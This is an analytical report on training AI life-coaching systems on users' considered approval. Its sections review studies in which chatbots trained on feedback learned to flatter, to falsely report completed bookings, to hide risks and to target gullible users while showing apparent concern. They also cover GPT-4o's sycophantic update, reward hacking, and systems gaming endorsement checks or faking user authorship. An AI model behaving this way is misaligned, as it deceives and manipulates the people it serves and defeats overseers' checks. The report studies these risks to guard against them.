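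Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes, developers may need to reconsider whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice about a highly persuasive system, but few teachers or friends could pass such a test either. Inaction can also be a bad baseline. Kanwal and Tran note that comparing against no intervention helps to limit manipulation but is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination.

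A practical compromise would be to ask Ana for her opinion of the league only twice. The developer could record it before the system argues for the league, and the independent body could ask her again later. The league would fail this check on her first answer, but so would many worthwhile acquired tastes.

### When developers keep whatever passes

Any of these checks can become a target if developers respond to failure by adjusting the system until it passes. Suppose a company's system does badly in the interviews. The engineers change its tone and try again, and after several attempts they release the version that passes. That version may have passed because it proposes better goals or because it manipulates people more subtly than the versions that failed.

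This can happen without anyone intending it. In the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, copying the most accurate programs was enough to make users' interests drift faster. Copying the versions that pass an endorsement check could similarly spread whatever helps a system pass.

Any check with consequences creates some selection, as the objection says, and a check without consequences would be pointless. But selection can be much weaker than training, which can use millions of ratings to adjust a system in great detail. Choosing one version out of twenty conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information, slightly more than the answers to four yes-or-no questions. This is too little to teach a system an elaborate way of deceiving interviewers, although it is enough to pick out a version that already has one.

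Repeated attempts make the endorsement check less reliable. If a manipulative version of a proposal has a one-in-five chance of passing each time, it has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

What happens after a failure therefore matters a great deal. The independent body could limit the number of attempts and interview new people each time. It could tell the company whether it passed but not which answers counted against it. It could also require the company to investigate why users regretted their goals before trying again, and not just tune the system further. For systems already on the market, it could keep a different set of questions in reserve. If a system passes the usual interviews but does much worse on the reserve questions, its developers have probably learned to satisfy the interviews without improving the goals.

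These rules only slow the process. Companies learn something from every verdict, and engineers take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Customers may also prefer products that have passed, which selects for passing even if no company tries to design for the check. A check that carries consequences will lose value with use, and somebody will have to keep replacing it.

A check can also become part of the objective by design. Kanwal and Tran's system maximizes an estimate of well-being within several limits, one of which concerns reflective endorsement:

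$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole course of events and $\theta_T$ is the person's final preference state. $D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if, looking back, she would have preferred some readily available alternative, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is how much dissatisfaction the developers will tolerate.

The limit is an improvement on maximizing endorsement because it gives the system no reason to raise endorsement beyond the required level. But the system still searches for policies that meet the limit, and it can do so by changing the person. By December, for example, Ana prefers the league to furniture, so she has nothing to regret. Kanwal and Tran therefore add separate caps on how much the system may shift someone's preferences in total and in a single step.

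### What the system should aim at instead

If endorsement is only a check, the system still needs something to pursue. The most modest option is to help people with goals they have already chosen. It is easier to verify that Ana finished a course than that she had a good year, and her later verdict would show whether the course was worth taking. But this option gives the system no guidance when she asks which goals to choose.

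Kanwal and Tran propose to aim at a person's true experienced well-being, which they define to include objective parts of flourishing as well as the satisfaction of her preferences. Nobody can observe this directly, so the system has to estimate it from behaviour, feedback and conversation. The estimate is another proxy, and a system could exploit its errors as it could those in a rating.

A developer would still gain something if the estimate and the check tended to fail in different circumstances. Suppose the system is trained to improve people's health, friendships and finances, and most of its users regret the goals it proposes. Their regret would reveal a problem that the training target did not capture. This benefit largely disappears if the estimate is itself based on users' stated approval.

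Kanwal and Tran add other limits that don't depend on endorsement. The system may not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, so it could not tell Ana that league prizes will cover her rent. When her preferences are unclear, it should protect her ability to shape her own future. That might favour building general skills and savings over spending a year getting good at one kind of puzzle. Taken too far, though, this limit would discourage any serious commitment, since raising a child or completing a long apprenticeship rules out other ways of living.

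Dworkin's view suggests aiming at things that are good in themselves, such as friendship and skilled work, but only if the person endorses them. Sunstein and Mill warned that such goods may not suit everyone. Requiring endorsement partly answers their objection, because Ana can reject a goal that doesn't suit her. But someone must still decide which goods to aim at.

A company knows its own system best, but Carroll and colleagues warn that economic incentives will often conflict with users' well-being. A regulator might be less interested in profit, but it would be choosing what millions of adults should aim for, the kind of paternalism Dworkin opposed. Letting users choose for themselves, for example by telling the system to put friendship ahead of income, seems the most attractive answer. However, someone still has to write the options and set the defaults, and a hurried choice among those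 options may be no more reflective than a click.

An outside body could leave those choices to users and regulate how the system presents them. Kanwal and Tran's model allows for this because it separates the system's actions from the *interaction structure*, meaning how the system frames options, presents information and asks for input. Designers and institutions control that structure, so they could, for example, require every proposal to appear beside real alternatives without ruling on which goals are worthwhile.

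The body would still have to decide how much regret is acceptable. If it withdrew every kind of goal that more than 10% of people regretted, the system might never suggest starting a business. A 60% limit would allow goals that most people regretted.

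## Does training on approval produce systems that engineer approval?

Critics of endorsement as a target predict that a system trained to win approval will learn to influence the people who give it. In the most direct test of this prediction, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

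### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to make the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, then collected ratings of the updated version. They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The experiment had four settings:

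- *Therapy.* The user wants to do something harmful, such as going back to a drug, and rewards support for it. The chatbot learned to encourage the user.
- *Booking.* The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- *Advice.* The user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping a medicine, and rates the chatbot again after deciding. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users took the step.
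- *Politics.* The user's question gives away their opinion. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The advice setting is the closest to a life-design system, because the user acts on a suggestion and then judges it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, since the simulated users who took the risky step had a good experience. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to steer people towards whatever they will later rate highly, but not that real people would rate such steps highly.

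Many real users would presumably object to a therapist who encouraged them to relapse. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with only a small share of users rewarding harmful support. The chatbot could see notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating the rest properly. In one comparison, the same man described losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot offered to help him find the causes of his stress. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family.

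In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the chatbot could also identify them from arbitrary traits, small differences in the opening message, or the user's next reply, though in some cases it made more mistakes. This matters for life-design systems because they keep detailed records of their users. In ordinary training, by contrast, a chatbot usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

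Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the result was not limited to one small model. When they had one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A developer who read that reasoning would have seen apparent concern for the user.

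The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of it. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was reliably best. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot learned harmful habits from the borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

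Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to reveal the problem. In the results for the therapy setting, higher scores are worse.

| | Flattery when answering questions | Flattery when judging a user's work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
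| Safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored about the same as the original. The one trained with safety examples scored better than the original but still encouraged harm in therapy conversations.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and began withdrawing it completely four days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

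OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. We therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings, although OpenAI said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

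OpenAI's tests before the release had generally gone well, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction. The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please people at the expense of helping them would still have done well.

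A *New York Times* investigation later in 2025 reported a similar decision. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that a model from that spring was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Managers overruled the team because trials showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update can't account for all of this, because one of the first warning signs dates to March, according to The Star's reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

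OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early. Its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But long-term satisfaction is close to the final objective, which favoured the puzzle league more strongly than Ana's monthly ratings did.

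### Where flattery in newer models comes from

Language models have become more prone to agreeing with users, according to Stanford research reported by Vladimir Gubailovsky of the Russian outlet TechInsider. This was one of three known weaknesses that had grown worse, while nearly half of those the team checked had faded, on average 16 months after researchers first described them.

Researchers often attribute flattery in AI models to training on human preferences, but two studies from late 2026 suggest that this training contributes less than they assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. Before preference training, the models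 already scored at least 92% of their later score on each of three flattery tests. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the rest. In one model, a later stage of training that rewarded verifiably correct answers raised agreement with users' opinions more than preference training had.

This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause most of the flattery in these models. Preference training could still contribute indirectly, because developers often have existing chatbots write the example answers, and those chatbots may have learned to flatter from people's ratings. It is also less certain that the flattery originates in the text stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier findings conflict on whether models flatter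 at that stage.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human preference judgements. In all three, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this was reasonable, since the user was often right. But when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the result depended on who was judging. The more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare chatbots, but a 2-point disadvantage in a collection designed to study people with diverse values. A company that asks users to rate advice about their own lives is probably closer to Chatbot Arena.

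The same researchers found that a model can become more agreeable without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A life-design system can hardly work without such a profile.

These findings are compatible with those of Williams and colleagues. Ordinary preference training uses a limited set of judgements, often from people the model has no information about, and many of those judgements reward honest answers. Williams and colleagues instead repeatedly optimized a chatbot for ratings from users it could learn to exploit. The harm from a flawed signal therefore depends on how hard developers optimize for it.

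### How much optimization is too much

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on an imperfect reward, or proxy, can help at first and then do harm. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and policies further in that direction score higher. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

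Suppose a coaching app has at most 12 minutes a day with each user. It spends $x$ minutes on planning, which helps, and $y$ minutes on praise, which doesn't. The user's benefit is $x$, but their approval is $x + 2y$.

| | Planning | Praise | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| When the 12 minutes are full | 4 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| At maximum approval | 0 | 12 | 24 | 0 |

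While the app has unused time, it raises approval fastest by adding two minutes of praise for every minute of planning, so the user also benefits from the added planning. Once all the time is used, it can raise approval only by replacing planning with praise. Approval then rises more slowly, and the user's benefit falls to zero.

That slowdown is the basis of Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and let $\lVert R \rVert$ be the length of the proxy's direction. Training should stop when

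$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

In the example, the angle is about 63 degrees and the threshold is 2. Approval rises by 2.24 per unit of distance until the time is full and by 0.71 after that, so the rule stops training at the best point on this path, where the benefit is 4. But a developer who thought the angle was at most 15 degrees would set the threshold at 0.58 and continue training until the benefit was gone.

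Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the kind of world, because it ends training as soon as more training might do harm, even if more would have helped.

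Applying the rule to a life-design system requires knowing how far users' approval could diverge from what is good for them, which defenders and critics of endorsement dispute. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers should limit optimization on principle. Karwowski and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest estimating this divergence by comparing the proxy with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement. For life goals, the best candidate may be independent interviews, although they can miss changes in values.

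Some flawed measures do no harm. If users rate every goal two points too high, the best goal still ranks first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a case like this to argue that the damage depends on whether a measure's errors favour what optimization selects. As optimization increases, true quality may rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

A rare option with a misleading score is especially dangerous, as an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. Three answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose a model initially gives them 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. Mild optimization mostly replaces the second answer with the first and raises average quality from 0.78 to about 0.85. Strong optimization eventually makes the model give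 the third answer almost every time, and quality falls to 0.4. A developer who looked only at the early results would think the reward was working.

The decline can also begin almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with an imperfect reward. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, its reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports similar divergence across several training methods, sometimes during the first pass through the training data.

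More data about people's preferences helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average improvement from training is at most roughly

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the possible answers vary in true quality, $K$ is how far training moves the model from where it began, $M$ is the number of comparisons people have made, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, further training can't be expected to help and risks exploiting errors in the data. If $p$ is 1%, 10,000 comparisons support a $K$ of about 4.6, and a million support about 9.2. A hundred times as much data doubles the useful amount of training and raises the possible improvement by about 41%. The formula closely fitted the experiments, though they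 used a large language model in place of people.

A company that waits a year for each user's verdict will have few verdicts, so by this reasoning it should optimize for them only lightly. The result also assumes that people's answers reflect fixed preferences plus random noise, so it doesn't cover a system that changes what Ana values.

### What nobody has tested

A sceptic can fairly object that none of this evidence concerns reflective endorsement. Williams and colleagues told the simulated users how to respond. They therefore assumed that some people would reward harmful advice, then showed that a chatbot could find and exploit them. They mention a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' judgements had similar effects, but the stakes were lower. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the ratings came after one or two exchanges. With conversations of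 up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbots did not become much more harmful than with one or two.

Someone who looks back on a whole year may see through flattery that worked in the moment, but over a year a system can also do more to change what she values.

Commercial developers also combine many signals. This can apparently limit flattery, since OpenAI's main reward had done so in GPT-4o before the update. But the balance seems fragile, because a few changes that each looked harmless were enough to upset it.

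Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained a system on people's delayed, considered endorsement of their life goals. The hindsight experiments on shopping advice used simulated outcomes and fixed preferences. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from how users react to its work, but the reactions are immediate and some come from simulated shoppers.

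*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), which is closer to this report's subject, uses records of real conversations to estimate what would happen if a health coach always used its software tools instead of never using them. Objective results improved for three of four types of user, but satisfaction improved for only one. This supports the worry that satisfaction is a poor guide to results. However, the ratings measured satisfaction with the conversations rather than with life, and the researchers did not train the coach on them.

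### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would have to separate better goals from better persuasion. Researchers could take two copies of the same system and train one, over several rounds, on the verdicts that users give six months after taking up a goal. They would then recruit new people and assign them at random to four groups. In each group, one copy would choose the goal and either the same copy or the other would provide the encouragement. After six months, independent interviewers would ask everyone, including those who had quit, whether they endorsed the goal. The results might look like this:

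| Share who endorse their goal | Encouragement from untrained copy | Encouragement from trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal from untrained copy | 60% | 73% |
| Goal from trained copy | 62% | 75% |

With these invented figures, nearly all the gain comes from the encouragement, as critics predict. If the 73% and the 62% were swapped, it would come from the choice of goals, as defenders hope. About 350 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

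Neither result would be conclusive on its own, because good encouragement can improve someone's year, and a trained system might choose goals that are merely easy to love. The researchers would also need to record what people learned, how their health and friendships changed, and what they thought of the goal before any encouragement began. A disclosure test within each group would show how much of the approval depended on what people hadn't been told.

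The test should be repeated after every round of training to see whether endorsement keeps rising after the other measures have stopped improving. Training a third copy on monthly ratings would show whether waiting for a considered judgment makes the target safer. With six months between rounds, five rounds would take at least two and a half years. The goals should be limited to hobbies and short courses because, if the critics are right, some participants will sincerely endorse a goal that served them badly.

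## Can people tell when their endorsement has been engineered?

A system gains less from manipulating its users if they recognize the manipulation when they think back. Ana might enjoy the praise she gets in March and realize by December that it had kept her in a league she never cared for. If most people had such realizations, manipulation would lower a system's reflective endorsement scores, and training would largely remove it. That defence depends on how often people notice manipulation and whether they notice the most harmful kinds.

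### Flattery and immediate approval

People tend to approve of flattering advice just after receiving it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Their 2025 preprint describes two experiments in detail.

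In one experiment, 804 people read about a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is in the wrong. The voters had blamed the person who posted it. Participants imagined being that person and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot designed either to flatter them or not to. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

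The table shows how much difference flattery made. The first two rows are in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Someone else's dilemma | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The results hardly changed after accounting for participants' personalities and attitudes to AI, so the effect wasn't limited to a gullible minority.

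The flattering replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to include that person's point of view. This may be one reason people didn't rate them lower. Readers can't easily tell what a reply leaves out, and in this case they needed the missing material to judge the reply.

These experiments are weaker evidence about considered judgement. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, and each saw only one kind of AI. Someone who rated the flattering chatbot highly might have changed her mind a month later if her sister still wasn't speaking to her. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The results are consistent with what happened with GPT-4o, whose flattering update users had liked in a small trial, but they don't show whether participants would have recognised the flattery later.

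Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation from none to severe on three risks: that it would lead the user to believe something false, to adopt a value judgement that wasn't really their own, or to act against their own values. A severe risk of false belief, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

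About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software. In one group of severe cases, Claude repeatedly called users' partners manipulative or toxic and told the users to leave them. The users accepted these judgments and returned for more.

To find out whether users minded, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, consistently across all three risks and across topics.

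People who rate conversations may not be typical. Each rating covers the whole conversation, so a user might have liked Claude's patience and paid little attention to its verdict on her husband. We also can't tell from the data how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. But if people usually noticed these risks and disliked them, we would expect lower ratings, not higher ones.

Anthropic's preference model did not reliably penalize disempowering answers either. The researchers tested it on 360 prompts that were likely to draw out such answers, such as a request for a moral verdict. As the number of answers the model could choose from rose to 32, it picked disempowering ones about as often as before. It therefore didn't favour them as strongly as the thumbs-up ratings might suggest. The program that classified the answers was noisy, and it sometimes counted the same advice as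 harmless only because the answer added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Approval after the harm

A fairer test of reflection is whether people change their minds after the influence has done some damage. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of such damage in some of its 1.5 million conversations. The user appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of them and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%.

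Many of the people in the second group had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted. Some regretted it at once and told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. People in the first group had come to believe, for example, that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

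The ratings differed in the same way. In the sample of rated conversations, those in which users had acted against their values got fewer thumbs-up than average, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs got more. Someone who sends a message that leads to a quarrel has a reason to reconsider it, but a false belief seems true to the person who holds it. She can examine it sincerely and approve of it again, and will probably keep doing so until she comes across evidence against it.

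This contrast partly results from how the researchers found the cases. They often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. Someone who sent an out-of-character message would not appear in the figures if she never realized it, or if she realized it but didn't go back to tell Claude. We therefore can't use the ratings to estimate what share of people notice when an AI has led them to act out of character. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, since they show that people can lose money or friends over a belief and still approve of the conversation that produced it.

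Hindsight worked much better in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, but there the researchers told buyers whether they had got what they needed. Many beliefs about life goals never get tested like that. Suppose a system wrongly tells Ana that she lacks the patience for woodwork. If she believes it, she won't try woodwork and discover the error, and even ten years of reflection might not correct her belief.

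### Choices people did not make

People can also be wrong about what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it, but in three of the fifteen rounds the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other one.

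Participants spotted only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including swaps they said afterwards they had suspected raises the figure to at most 26%. When they missed a swap, participants explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some of their reasons could not have been the real ones. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

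Looks are a matter of taste, and people may not care much which stranger they picked, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) repeated the trick with moral opinions. Participants filled in a survey about issues in the news, and a hidden mechanism in the clipboard reversed the meaning of two statements they had already rated. When participants went back over their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

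The new opinion can also last. Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2018) secretly altered people's answers to questions about politics, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they answered the same questions again a week later, their views had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was much larger among people who had also argued for the altered answers as their own.

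People won't accept every alteration. Half of the political alterations failed, and someone who had spent a year making furniture could not be persuaded that she had spent it playing puzzles. Participants also had no reason to suspect a conjuring trick. But a life-design system could leave the goal unchanged and misreport the user's reasons for it, because it keeps the record of what she has said. If Ana mentioned in January that she missed her colleagues, the system might tell her in March, "You said you wanted to compete again." It might then ask why competition matters to her, which is an ordinary coaching question. The political experiment suggests that answering it would make the false reason more convincing to her.

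The system could do this by accident. A language model may summarize a long conversation badly, and users may accept the summary without checking it, as some of Tempo's testers did.

This is a problem for tests of endorsement, such as Bruckner's, that rely on a person's knowledge of her own history. Ana might pass that test if she sincerely but wrongly remembers choosing the league for the competition. An interviewer could guard against this by showing her what she wrote in January instead of the system's summary of it.

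### Real and apparent authorship

People notice and care when a system doesn't hide its part in choosing a goal. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write about their past year. Some then wrote three goals for the new year, while the others had to copy out, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections. Another language model scored how specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound the goals were, and human raters who checked a sample largely agreed with its scores.

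| | Wrote their own goals | Received AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| How well-formed the goals were (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals were theirs (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Goals reflected what they truly wanted (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The AI's goals scored higher on quality, but people cared less about them and did less to pursue them. People also remembered them less well two weeks later, even though these goals contained more numbers and deadlines. Statistically, the loss of ownership accounted for most or all of the gap in commitment, confidence and importance, while goal quality accounted for none of it. This loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with little confidence in their own abilities, who may be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

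This gives some support to using endorsement as a target. A system trained on people's considered approval would have scored badly if it had handed them finished goals, even well-formed ones, so training would have favored a different approach.

The experiment was more restrictive than most products would be, because participants couldn't edit the goals, reject them or ask for others. The figures on action are self-reported by the 332 people who returned after two weeks. Chi and colleagues did not vary ownership separately from authorship, so something else about the AI's goals, such as a poor fit with people's circumstances, may have lowered both ownership and commitment. A well-formed goal also isn't necessarily worthwhile, even if, like "Win forty league matches by 30 June", it is specific, measurable and time-bound.

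A company that saw these results would want to close the gap between 46.6% and 72.8%. It could ask users what they care about, offer several options, and let them choose and word the goal. Or it could have the system choose the goal and make users feel as though they had chosen it themselves.

Psychologists know several ways to produce that feeling. Chi and colleagues cite research showing that people feel more ownership of AI-written text when they type a longer prompt, and that they value a product more when they put effort into assembling it, whatever its quality. In another study, people completed more daily tasks when the reminders were recordings of their own voice. A life-design system could use these findings by asking Ana twenty questions, proposing the league in phrases from her answers, letting her choose a team name and having her record a message to her future self. She would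 probably feel that the goal was hers, even if the system had chosen the league before asking her anything.

Training on ownership ratings, or on whether people act, would reward real and apparent authorship equally if both raised the scores equally. But if Ana really chooses, she may choose furniture. If the system can earn higher ratings from her in the league, apparent authorship has the advantage because it keeps her there while making her feel in charge. If the system would do equally well with any goal she picked, letting her write her own may be the easiest way to raise the scores. We should therefore expect apparent authorship mainly where a system gains from steering people. This is a prediction from incentives, since Chi and colleagues didn't train a system on their results.

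An auditor could tell the two apart by checking whether users' answers affect what the system proposes. The auditor could give the system Ana's real answers, then the answers of someone with very different interests. If it proposes the league both times, and also proposes the same goal to both people in hundreds of other pairs, the questions are there to make people feel consulted. Asking Ana how much she feels the goal is hers would not reveal this.

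Acting on a goal also doesn't show that people have made it their own. In a trial of AI career coaching that Chi and colleagues discuss, people who used the coach made more progress in two weeks than people who got no support, but no more than people who answered similar questions in writing. Compared with the written questions, the coach gave people a stronger sense that someone was holding them to account, but it did not improve the match between their goals and their values.

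### Effects that only a comparison reveals

People can't see some effects on themselves because they don't know how things would have gone otherwise. For example, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the trial, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, work or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

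Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, whose conversations about hobbies also included advice. Participants were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% followed advice that a language model had classed as high-stakes, which meant consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

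People who had followed the advice also rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. The difference was almost exactly the same for advice about hobbies, though a company surveying its users would be pleased with the higher ratings. On a combined measure of mood, health and well-being, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation and about the same by the follow-up.

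So advice about people's problems did no more for their well-being than a chat about hobbies, although many of those who followed it felt that it had helped. They may have been right, because the advice might have helped in ways that a well-being questionnaire doesn't record, such as getting them to see a doctor. Or they may have felt better for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, since people who follow advice may be more motivated to improve their lives. A participant couldn't tell which was true by thinking about her own case, because she couldn't know how she would have felt if she had talked about hobbies instead.

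In the same trial, participants whose chatbot had information about them followed its advice slightly more often than those whose chatbot had none (77.7% against 73.6%), and reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. Even so, they did no better than the control group. Luettgau and colleagues tested a single short conversation with one model and blocked any reply that looked harmful, so their results may not apply to a system that coaches someone for a year.

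A trial of an AI agent for career reflection points to a less welcome effect. Over four days, young adults chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. Some did this by talking with an agent built on GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions in an online form. The larger of the trial's two studies recruited 277 people, and 224 finished.

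*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) analysed the transcripts. Judging by what participants wrote, sessions usually went well. In the larger study, the average rating of how firmly participants stated their plans, on a five-point scale, rose from 4.11 in their first message of a session to 4.32 in their last. A developer who read only the conversations would have concluded that the agent helped people make up their minds.

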